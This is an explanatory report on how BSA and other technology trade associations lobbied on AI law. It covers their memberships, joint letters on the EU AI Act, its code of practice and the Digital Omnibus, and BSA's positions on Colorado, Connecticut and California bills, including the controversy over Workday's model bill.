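# BSA | The Software Alliance and other technology trade associations on AI law: alliances and disagreements

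## Whom do BSA and the other associations represent?

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, is a trade association that its member companies fund to represent them before governments. Its members sell enterprise software, meaning software for businesses and public bodies. For more than a decade it was called BSA | The Software Alliance. Its board voted in late 2024 to return to the original name, and BSA (2025) announced the change on 6 January 2025. Victoria Espinel, chief executive since 2013, said the name would help clarify the association's work.

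BSA works in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. In the first five months of 2025, according to its own index of AI filings, BSA wrote or testified on bills in Washington State, Virginia, Maryland, California and Texas, and commented on South Korea's AI Basic Act.

BSA's most recent member list, in a footnote to its 10 July 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, has 44 names (BSA, 2026). They include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and Workday, which sells hiring software and has also offered state legislators a model bill. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple are not on the list. *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023), written for a House subcommittee in October 2023, listed 40 members. OpenAI and Cohere, which both train large language models, were not yet among them. Microsoft and IBM were, so BSA already represented companies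 that build AI models, but with OpenAI it now also represents a company at the very front of the field.

### The other six

Six more associations lobby on the same laws, sometimes in joint letters with BSA and sometimes alone. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) dates from 1916 and represents large technology companies worldwide, including hardware makers. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members. ITI says in NASCIO's *Information Technology Industry Council* that its public-sector team presses federal, state and local governments on how they buy technology.

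The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom. Besides lobbying, CCIA challenges laws in court when it considers them unconstitutional or harmful to innovation. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists board members from Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar.

TechNet is a network of chief executives and other senior executives. Its reach extends beyond software to the gig economy, energy, transportation, venture capital and finance, according to TechNet's *Our Story*. It runs a lobbying program in all 50 states. TechNet's *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 slide deck for New Mexico legislators, puts its membership at 100 companies. In June 2026, TechNet's site listed executives of Google, Amazon, Intuit, Box and Etsy on its executive council. TechNet's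 *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Shopify among the new members.

NetChoice represents online businesses and is the most openly opposed to regulation in general. Its *About Us* page lists "limited government" among its principles. It often sues states. In a May 2026 complaint against Nebraska's social media law, NetChoice (2026) named YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Reddit, Snap and Nextdoor as members. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) testified against an AI bill in Connecticut.

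The US Chamber of Commerce lobbies for business in general, and technology is only one of its subjects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) described its members as companies "small and large" and counted state and local chambers as partners. Chamber of Progress, which is not affiliated with the US Chamber, calls itself a center-left coalition of the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon were members in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). According to its own posts, Chamber of Progress expanded into the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2024.

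| Association | Whom it speaks for | Some members | Where it lobbies | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Sellers of software to businesses | Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce, Workday | Washington, the states, Brussels, Asia | BSA |
| ITI | Large technology companies, hardware included | Apple, Google, Amazon, Intel | Washington, the states (on procurement), governments abroad, including on EU technology rules | Technology Magazine |
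| CCIA | Internet, technology and communications companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, EchoStar | Washington, the states, Brussels, London | CCIA |
| TechNet | Technology companies from startups to giants | Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Box | Washington and all 50 states | TechNet |
| NetChoice | Online businesses, many of them consumer platforms | Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit, Snap | Washington and the states | NetChoice |
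| US Chamber of Commerce | Business in general | Companies of all sizes | Washington, with state and local chambers as partners | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, from a center-left position | Google, Apple, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz | Washington, the states, the EU, the UK | Bloomberg Law |

The memberships overlap a good deal. Google belongs to five of the seven associations: ITI, CCIA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and, through YouTube, NetChoice. Amazon belongs to four and Apple to at least three. BSA's overlap is mainly with TechNet. OpenAI, Cohere, Shopify and Box belong to both, and TechNet has named the chief operating officer of Zoom, a BSA member, as its chair.

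BSA is the only one of the six technology associations without the big consumer platforms as members. The associations don't divide neatly into business sellers and consumer companies, though, because Google and Amazon sell a great deal of computing and software to businesses, and Microsoft and OpenAI have enormous consumer products. Most BSA members make a tool that another company buys and uses on members of the public. Much of what BSA asks for follows from this shared position in the supply chain.

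### A hiring tool as an example

Suppose a software firm builds an AI tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and sells it to a bank. In most AI bills, the software firm is the developer, the company that designs or produces the system, and the bank is the deployer, the company that uses it.

When the bank turns an applicant down, it makes a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care or something of similar weight. Laws usually define high-risk AI as AI used for such decisions, although each law draws the line differently. In 2023, Espinel included decisions about eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance and physical places open to the public. That definition covers the hiring tool, but it would not cover a program for sorting digital files that the same firm sold to the bank.

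Under her proposed test, duties would apply when a developer had specifically designed a system to make consequential decisions, or when a company was using it to make them. If the bank bought an ordinary text-analysis program and its recruiters started ranking candidates with it, the bank would have duties under the second condition, even though the seller had never intended the program for hiring.

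An impact assessment is a company's own documented review of an AI system. Espinel said its purpose is to identify the system's risks, quantify the possible harm, and record the steps taken to reduce it. For example, the bank might notice that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, measure how many more women than men it rejects as a result, and record how it corrected the ranking. Under Espinel's proposal, the software firm would instead carry out a "design evaluation" covering what a developer can know before the sale.

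If the bank recruited in both Colorado and Texas, it and its supplier would have to satisfy both states' laws. According to TechNet's summary for the New Mexico legislators, Colorado's 2024 act put duties on developers and deployers, including documentation and a route of appeal, while Texas's 2025 law prohibited a list of intentional harms, including unlawful discrimination. Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress could use it to replace the two sets of duties with a single national one, or to override them and put little in their place, so the word alone does not indicate how strict the resulting law would be.

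### BSA's standing requests

For years, BSA has asked legislators for roughly the same four things: that rules scale with the risk of a use, that duties fit a company's role, that companies carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses, and that the law be national.

The third request has the longest history. In June 2021, after a year of work with its member companies, BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a voluntary framework for reducing unintended bias in AI systems. *Confronting Bias* set out a way to perform impact assessments from a system's design through its use, along with good practices for dealing with the risks found. By autumn 2023 BSA wanted legislators to make something like it compulsory. On 29 September it presented *AI Snapshot* (2023) to the National Conference of State Legislatures, with slides on the distinct roles of developers and deployers, risk management programs,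 and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Espinel took the same points to Congress less than three weeks later, writing that documents like her own association's framework "are not enough, and new guardrails are needed".

She asked Congress to require three things of companies:

- a risk management program, meaning standing policies, procedures and staff for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems
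- an impact assessment every year for each high-risk use
- a public certification that the company had met both requirements

The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, would be able to examine the assessments in the course of an investigation.

This is a real concession for an industry lobby, since it would create new legal duties, enforced by a regulator, where Congress had imposed none. But the concession is limited, because each company would write its own assessment and certify its own compliance, and the regulator would read the assessment only once it had some reason to investigate. BSA's members also had a head start because they had helped write the framework. Espinel pointed out that several state privacy laws already required impact assessments for certain activities, so many companies would be extending a familiar process instead of starting a new one.

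BSA's commercial interest is plainest in the argument about roles. Espinel based that argument on what each company knows. The developer knows the features of the training data, the system's known limits and its intended uses, but generally cannot see what happens after the sale. The deployer knows how its staff actually use the system, who checks the results, and whether anyone has complained. A law that requires either company to provide information only the other has will not work well. This seems right, and privacy law has long made a similar distinction between the company that decides why to collect data and the one that processes it on instructions.

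But the same reasoning moves liability away from BSA's members and toward their customers. In the same testimony, Espinel asked that service providers be exempt from the civil rights provision of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill the House committee had passed in 2022. Otherwise, she argued, a provider could be held liable for a customer's discrimination without any way of knowing which data led to which decision. This argument is persuasive for a company that only stores the bank's files, but less so for the firm that built the ranking tool, because that firm chose how the tool scores people and could test it for bias before selling it. Espinel's design evaluations partly answer this objection, since they would leave developers with duties of their own.

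By July 2026 BSA had added a third role, the integrator, which modifies or builds on a system before it reaches the deployer. If the software firm in the example had built its hiring tool on a language model from OpenAI, OpenAI would be the developer of the model and the software firm would look more like an integrator. The change reflects how companies now build such products. It also divides responsibility among three parties, and some duties could be left to none of them unless a law specifies which party has each duty.

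The 2026 letter lists seven priorities, starting with the familiar two, risk and role. BSA still held that regulators should be able to request documents when they suspect a violation, and it opposed routine reporting. It accepted a duty to embed machine-readable information about origin in AI-generated images, audio and video, but rejected visible labels, arguing that people can easily remove or fake them. It also asked for safety rules only for the most capable models and for a national standard that preempts state law.

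In 2023, Espinel called for "clear, nationwide rules" on AI without saying what should happen to state laws. In its letter to the committee in the summer of 2026, BSA explicitly asks Congress to override them. The letter's three-page list of priorities also omits impact assessments, the center of the earlier program. A list that short cannot include every position an association holds, and BSA did not withdraw its request for the assessments, so the omission is only weak evidence that its position changed.

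BSA's latest request is for lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. It made the request at the start of December 2026, citing lower costs for companies in every sector, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). BSA was arguing more for firms that build on AI models, and for their customers, than for firms that sell access to their own models.

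### How to read a joint letter

An association that signs a joint letter has accepted its text, but readers cannot tell from the signature who wrote the letter, which demands the association cares about most, or what it would have asked for alone. Groups with different members often sign the version that none of them objects to. An association's own letters and testimony are therefore better evidence of its position, and a joint letter is most informative when read alongside them.

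A missing signature is even weaker evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber, but not BSA, CCIA or Chamber of Progress. Senator Ted Cruz's framework included the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. BSA may have disliked the framework, its members may have failed to agree, or nobody may have asked in time. Its absence from the list is equally consistent with all three. Microsoft is listed under its own name, so at least one prominent BSA member backed a proposal that BSA did not sign.

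An association's positions are better evidence of its members' views when those members control it. According to BSA's *Global Membership*, global members have a seat on the board and a vote on strategy, and BSA includes them on its policy filings. Members often appoint senior people to the board. When Avalara, Cohesity, PTC and Veeam joined in late 2025, BSA (2025) announced that the top lawyer of each would become a board member. Chamber of Progress's corporate partners, by contrast, have no vote on its positions and no veto over them, and the group says in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* that it does not speak for individual companies. A letter from BSA is therefore fair evidence of what its members could collectively accept, though not of what Microsoft or OpenAI in particular wants. A letter from Chamber of Progress is much poorer evidence of what Google wants, even though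 Google helps fund the group.

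## What did the associations ask for together on the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include systems used in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and systems that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. The bank's hiring tool would be high-risk. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, for example by marking AI-generated images. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, BSA (2021) called the focus on high-risk uses "a sound approach".

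General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. By autumn 2023 the European Parliament wanted duties on the models themselves, which negotiators often called foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November arguing that the risk lies in applications and that a code of conduct, at first without sanctions, should govern the models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies and warned that it could jeopardize the whole Act.

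The trade associations had made much the same argument for more than a year. Three of the seven, BSA, CCIA and ITI, signed all five main joint texts on the Act between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | Subject | Signatories | Which of the seven signed | Named leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | Keeping the Act focused on risky uses | 15 | BSA, CCIA, ITI | CCIA |
| 27 November 2023 | General-purpose models and copyright | 6 | BSA, CCIA, ITI | None |
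| 8 August 2024 | More time for a consultation | 11 | BSA, CCIA, ITI | None |
| May 2025 | The draft code of practice | 10 | BSA, CCIA, ITI | None |
| 10 April 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act | 15 | BSA, CCIA, ITI, Chamber of Progress | None |

TechNet and NetChoice signed none of the five Brussels letters, which is unsurprising because they lobby mainly in Washington and the states. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU signed three, but it is a separate organization from the US Chamber of Commerce.

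### General-purpose models and copyright

In September 2022, BSA (2022) led ten associations in asking the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and hurt open-source development. BSA also joined carmakers and retailers in a broader paper urging Parliament to stay close to the Commission's original text, as Mangin reported in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

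A year later, the associations made a milder request. In the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), the 15 associations accepted that the Act could cover general-purpose systems, but only when used for high-risk applications. CCIA Europe, CCIA's Brussels arm, led the effort and gave critical infrastructure and health care as examples. The signatories also wanted a shorter list of high-risk uses, narrower bans, and no duplication of existing law on data protection or copyright.

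The associations also asked that developers be able to forbid high-risk uses of their systems, or to limit their liability for what third parties do. A model company could then prohibit the use of its model for hiring in its terms, and a bank that ignored the clause would carry the legal risk. This is fair if the model company enforces its terms, but otherwise the clause protects the company and does little for job applicants.

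The November letter came nine days after the paper from France, Germany and Italy, and nine days before a negotiating session scheduled for 6 December. BSA (2023) posted it as its own "Multi-Industry Letter", which at most hints that BSA organized it. In the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), the six signatories objected to classifying models as "highly capable" or "high impact" using criteria with no clear link to risk. They also opposed new copyright duties for training data, because EU law already let rights holders opt out of text and data mining.

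The same six asked for one extra rule that would create a formal mechanism for foundation model developers to share information about their models' capabilities and limitations with deployers. Many BSA members build products on models that other companies train, and they would struggle to meet their own duties without this information.

The associations lost on their two main objections. Articles 53 to 55 of the final Act put binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, from August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that these duties cover copyright and that the Act has a separate class for models with "systemic risk". The Act came closer to the associations' request about information, because Article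 53 also requires model providers to supply documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, though this does not prove that the letter had any influence.

### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. On 30 July 2024 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, opened a consultation on the code, with a deadline of 10 September. Eleven associations asked for at least two more weeks in the *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024), saying that six weeks during the summer recess left too little time to consult their members.

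The associations got eight more days to respond to the consultation on general-purpose AI. EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Request to Extend Deadline for Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024) records that the Commission agreed to extend the period to 18 September after the joint letter was published, and Digital Policy Alert's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the same closing date. The evidence of success is stronger for this request than for any of the other joint requests, but EuroISPA, an association of internet providers, had signed the letter itself and reported the order of events without giving the Commission's reasons. The US Chamber responded to the consultation separately, in *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments* (Chorlins, 2024).

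In May 2025, when the code was nearly finished, ten associations published *Putting Simplification into Action*. They called the latest draft too complex and objected in particular to compulsory third-party involvement in risk assessments, complicated notification and reporting, copyright measures that went beyond the Act, and unclear effects on companies further down the supply chain. They asked for a much simpler text and enough time to comply.

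The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary to sign and creates no binding obligations of its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. BSA and CCIA had signed the same complaint about the draft weeks earlier, but they reacted very differently to the final version.

BSA (2025) welcomed the code's more flexible text, with better protection for trade secrets, closer alignment with the Act's scope and a reference to the existing copyright exception for text and data mining. It said some of its concerns had been "partially addressed" and others remained. Boniface de Champris said in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), issued the same day, that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden". He objected to its rules on external evaluations and thought the copyright section had got worse, citing complaint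 handling, vague processes for new opt-outs and specific requirements for search engines. Google belongs to CCIA but not BSA, which may explain part of the difference, although Microsoft, a BSA member, also runs a search engine.

The two associations differed partly in tone. Three weeks later BSA (2025) called the chapters on copyright and systemic risk "complex and burdensome", and both associations complained that the official guidance had come too late. But BSA began with what it had gained, and BSA (2025) reposted an Agence Europe report that described the association as "more open" to the code's improvements.

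Some members of the European Parliament thought industry had gained too much. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they objected that the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant late changes, even though most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft. If so, the AI companies had their own access to the drafters, which makes it even harder to attribute any change to the associations' May statement.

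### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal would also let the Commission bring the dates forward, with as little as six months' notice for the listed uses. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in January, accepted the two dates and asked lawmakers to make them fixed.

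The *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), issued by 15 associations on 10 April 2026, welcomed the fixed dates that Parliament and the member states had both already backed. The postponement is the biggest change in the Omnibus, but the Commission had proposed it almost five months before the joint statement. Earlier lobbying may have helped. Pinsent Masons reported that a group of business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act in 2025. But the late standards were reason enough for a delay.

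The points in the April statement that negotiators had not yet settled are a better test of the associations' influence. The associations got less than they wanted on most of them.

The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The associations asked for twelve months, and wanted the grace period to also cover new systems and a second labelling duty. According to White & Case, the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gives existing systems until 2 December 2026 and new ones no extra time. The grace period for existing systems is therefore four months, two months shorter than the Commission had proposed.

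The signatories also backed an amendment from Parliament under which AI in a group of product sectors would have been regulated mainly by those sectors' own safety laws. The final text does this for machinery. For other products, the Commission may later limit the AI Act's application where the sector's law already has equivalent requirements.

The associations supported others' existing proposals to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and the Omnibus bans such systems. They also asked that companies not have to register systems outside the high-risk class. That request probably failed. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026), issued when negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, Hadrien Valembois counted only two true simplifications, the postponement and the machinery exemption, and said the agreement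 diluted or reversed many of the Commission's other measures. Freshfields pointed out that the postponement does not change the underlying obligations.

### What BSA asked for alone

BSA's own submissions go furthest beyond the joint texts on how to divide duties between developers and deployers. The Act calls the developer the "provider", and early drafts called the deployer the "user". In its 2021 recommendations, BSA complained that the draft concentrated on providers, and it asked for users to take on more of the risk management. It argued that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to identify and reduce the risk.

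BSA proposed that the developer of a general-purpose AI system should not count as its provider. A customer that put the system to a high-risk use would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under this rule, a bank that bought a general language model and used it to rank job applicants would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, even though it had not trained the model. In their joint call of September 2023, the associations asked only for "a fair balance of responsibilities", which could mean BSA's rule or a much milder one.

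A good argument for BSA's rule is that only the bank decided to use the model for hiring. But the rule fits poorly with BSA's own argument for dividing duties by knowledge, since the bank knows very little about how the developer trained the model. The information-sharing mechanism in the November 2023 letter would have only partly solved this problem, because a bank that learns of a flaw in a model may still be unable to fix it.

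The 2021 paper also makes requests closer to the coalition's. BSA wanted a narrower list of high-risk uses in employment, where the draft's reference to "task allocation" could cover software that merely routes phone calls. It objected to requirements that no company could meet, such as data sets "free of errors", and to giving regulators access to source code.

By 2025 BSA was concentrating on companies that adapt other companies' models, the group it would later call integrators. The Commission's draft guidelines used the amount of training computation to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. BSA (2025) called this arbitrary and asked for a test based on a model's capabilities instead. Under its proposal, a company that modifies a model would take on a provider's duties only if its changes significantly increased the model's core capabilities and risks. Valembois gave the example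 of a firm that adjusts a model to filter emails. The joint statement of the same month mentioned unclear effects on downstream companies but proposed no such test. The final guidelines kept the computing threshold, and BSA (2026) was still asking for a capability-based approach in January 2026.

BSA has also defended the companies that train the models. In April 2026, commenting on draft rules for the AI Office's inspections, BSA asked the Commission to remove every reference to giving third parties access to model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. It argued that outside evaluators could do their job through controlled access, and that holding the weights would let them retrain a model or put it to other uses. It added that the code of practice does not require such access. A year earlier BSA had complained that the draft code went beyond the Act, but now it was citing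 the finished code to limit what the Commission could demand. The security concern is real, although retraining a model is also one way for evaluators to test how easily its safeguards can be removed.

In its January 2026 paper, CCIA Europe also separately asked for the relief given to smaller companies to cover companies of every size, and for an exemption from marking AI-generated computer code. The first request would mainly help large firms, and CCIA defended it by arguing that a system's danger depends on its use, not on the size of its maker.

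### Pressure through Washington

Some of the associations also took their objections to the US government. On 21 March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the American and European officials who chaired the Trade and Technology Council, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken and the Commission's Margrethe Vestager. Like the Brussels coalition, it opposed treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk and wanted narrower bans. It also objected to export bans and to giving regulators access to source code, which BSA had opposed in 2021. The US Chamber made European AI law a matter for transatlantic trade talks by sending these fairly conventional requests to both governments.

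A letter to President Trump on 12 March 2025 was far more confrontational. Stieffatre reported in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* that the signatories wanted Washington to "assertively engage foreign governments to deter adoption of detrimental AI policies". They described the EU's rules as "highly prescriptive", feared that other countries would copy them, and wanted AI included in future trade negotiations. The administration was already receptive, having criticized the EU for overregulating AI and threatened tariffs over its digital rules.

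CCIA, TechNet, the US Chamber and the Software & Information Industry Association (a different group from BSA, despite the similar name) were among the 14 signatories. BSA, ITI, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did not sign. As with Senator Cruz's framework, BSA's absence is not evidence that it disagreed. CCIA evidently saw no conflict between lobbying in Brussels and in Washington. Two months after asking Trump to push back against foreign AI rules, it joined BSA and ITI in telling EU policymakers that it looked forward to working with them on the code.

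## How did BSA differ from the others on state bills about high-risk AI?

American states considered a series of similar bills on AI used for consequential decisions. In 2024 BSA mostly tried to amend these bills, while several other associations tried to stop them. In 2025 and 2026 BSA also opposed some, mainly because of the requirements they would place on developers.

| Bill | BSA's position | Other associations | Outcome |
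|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | "Significant concerns", then "generally workable" | CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress cited its failure as a warning to Colorado | Failed in May 2024 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Called its core a "strong foundation" and asked for edits | Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber sought a veto | Became law in 2024, replaced in 2026 |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | "Aligns well", then opposed unless amended | NetChoice had opposed the 2023 version | Did not become law |
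| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Opposed in 2025 | CCIA and TechNet opposed in 2025 | Stalled in the Senate |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Objected to its liability rules and scope | The US Chamber later sought changes to the rules under it | Became law in May 2026 |

### Colorado's first AI act

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first US law to put broad duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On 24 April 2024, while the bill was still in committee, BSA (2024) wrote to the chair of the state Senate's Judiciary Committee that the bill's two core sections, one on developers and one on deployers, "create a strong foundation". BSA also praised the bill for requiring impact assessments, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone, and not giving individuals the right to sue under the law (a private right of action).

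BSA wanted a narrower definition of a consequential decision. The bill covered decisions affecting the "availability, cost, or terms" of a service, as well as access to it. BSA asked that it cover only eligibility decisions that result in a person getting or not getting the service. An AI system that rejects loan applicants would be covered by either definition. A system that only sets their interest rates would probably not be covered by BSA's, even if it set higher rates for one ethnic group than another.

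The bill also required a developer to tell the attorney general and every known customer if it discovered, or heard from a deployer, that its system had discriminated. Deployers would have to tell the attorney general too. BSA wanted to remove both duties. It argued that a developer may have no continuing relationship with its customers, and that one customer's discriminatory use does not make everyone else's use discriminatory. The second argument works if a bank has misused a sound hiring tool, but if the tool itself is at fault, the other customers need the warning.

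BSA's third major request was to remove the section on general-purpose AI models, which it argued regulated a kind of technology instead of a risky use. BSA had made the same argument in Brussels.

Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber doubted that Colorado needed the law. In testimony dated 15 April, Chamber of Progress (2024) urged the committee to reject the bill and strengthen existing civil rights law instead, so that the same rules would apply to discrimination with or without AI. It added that the source of a biased result cannot always be traced, and that the disclosure duties would reveal business information to competitors. It repeated these points in its veto request of 10 May, *SB 205* (2024). Michael Richards had also asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto on 7 May, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 205* (2024). He complained that nobody had first identified the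 gaps in existing law, and warned that compliance costs could keep small businesses from using AI.

Polis signed the bill but expressed reservations. On 24 May, 16 organizations, including CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, sent him AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They wrote that the law was "not ready for implementation", that legislators had rushed it through in less than four weeks, and that most of their objections remained unanswered. BSA had asked a month earlier for Colorado and Connecticut to align their bills, but these groups criticized the attempt because it had forced Colorado businesses to follow Connecticut's amendments to guess how Colorado's bill would change.

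BSA, ITI, NetChoice and the US Chamber did not sign the letter. The US Chamber had just asked for a veto, so its absence plainly does not mean approval. BSA's later presentation to the state's AI task force, *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), is much better evidence of BSA's position. In that presentation, on 16 September, BSA said it appreciated the law's focus on high-risk uses, its separate roles for developers and deployers, its required assessments and risk management programs, and its single enforcer. BSA still worried that the law could cover companies that do not develop high-risk AI. In April it had wanted the incident reporting duty removed, but now it asked for clarification, including a threshold.

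### Connecticut

BSA's view of Connecticut's SB 2 changed within days. On 22 April 2024, Jenkins reported in *BSA Voices Concerns Over State AI Bills* (2024) that BSA had written to the bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, about "significant concerns". Two days later, Matthew Lenz, BSA's head of state advocacy, said in BSA's *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (2024) that the latest version took "a generally workable approach".

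Maroney's revised text had come out on 23 April. In its Colorado letter, BSA cited the revision as the model for dropping both the discrimination reports and the section on general-purpose models. The revision apparently met two of BSA's main objections, which would explain the change of tone.

SB 2 failed when the legislature adjourned on 8 May, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In their letter to Polis, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress quoted Lamont's warning that one state should not regulate AI alone. BSA also preferred a federal law but had been willing to support a state bill in the meantime.

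Connecticut passed another AI bill, SB 5, in 2026, and the governor signed it despite a veto request from CCIA. That request doesn't show what BSA thought of SB 5, because the two groups had often disagreed about state bills. Neither Connecticut's law nor Colorado's amended one requires bias audits of hiring tools, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). Since 1 October, covered employers in Connecticut have had to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

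### Workday's model bill

Critics thought the 2024 bills already suited the software industry too well. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the Colorado committee that the working group behind Connecticut's legislation had included four representatives from AI companies and their associations but none from unions or civil rights groups. CDT also said that key parts of the text matched, almost word for word, a model bill from Workday, a BSA member that sells hiring software.

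The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language closely resembling Workday's model bill, a template that legislators can adapt, in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington State. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Maroney said he had considered the company's ideas after receiving its draft.

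The critics objected mainly to the "controlling factor" test, which CDT's Matt Scherer called "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday's draft would cover only tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision. If the bank's recruiter glanced at the AI ranking of job applicants and then approved it, the bank could say that the recruiter controlled the decision and that the law did not apply. The bank would then not have to tell applicants that it had used the tool.

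Under the model, companies would also assess their own systems, with no independent audit to catch a false claim of exemption, and workers would have no right to sue. Critics doubted that state attorneys general had the staff or expertise to make up for this.

Workday replied that a decision made by an informed person who uses AI but stays in control differs from one that AI controls. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that the California bill gave the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department power to oversee compliance. Lenz, answering for BSA the charge that the bills were industry-friendly, said "that's certainly news to us." His surprise is understandable, since BSA had just sent the sponsors in Connecticut and California a list of requested changes, but an industry can ask for changes to a bill that already favors it.

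The critics have the stronger argument about the test. Human review can be a safeguard, but Workday's wording would let a company escape the law by overstating its own review. There is some evidence that companies use such exemptions. CDT cited research by Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society on New York City's hiring law, which also covers only tools with a dominant effect on the decision. The researchers found that few companies were publishing the audits or notices the law requires.

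Colorado used a looser test: whether AI was a "substantial factor" in the decision. CDT thought this test would still let most vendors opt out by adding a disclaimer to their marketing.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions with three model bills. Pham and colleagues counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. Only nine bills were highly similar to Workday's model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. Twelve were highly similar to a rival model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Pham and colleagues suggested that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the decline of Workday's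 model.

These numbers probably understate Workday's influence. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, and Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their threshold even though Maroney had acknowledged considering the draft. Sentence matching also misses ideas that a legislator has reworded. Still, nine bills in more than two years falls far short of control over state AI law.

### California's AB 2930

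California's AB 331 (2023) would have let individuals sue. NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and dozens of other business groups opposed it. They wrote that the private right of action was "simply not feasible" (He, 2024, *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*). The bill failed. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2024 with AB 2930, she removed that right and made other changes the opponents had suggested.

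AB 2930 required impact assessments from developers and deployers, used the controlling factor test, and allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination. Workday said it was "pleased to have contributed" to the bill. Microsoft supported it, after taking no position on its predecessor, AB 331.

BSA was more cautious than these two members. In April it told Bauer-Kahan that her bill "aligns well" with its own framework but asked for several changes. Mitchell (2024) reported in *BSA Urges Changes in California AI Impact Assessment Bill* that by 27 August BSA opposed the bill unless she amended it. Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, said the latest version was still unworkable and needed to be clearer about the different companies involved in an AI system. The bill did not become law.

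### Where BSA's support stopped

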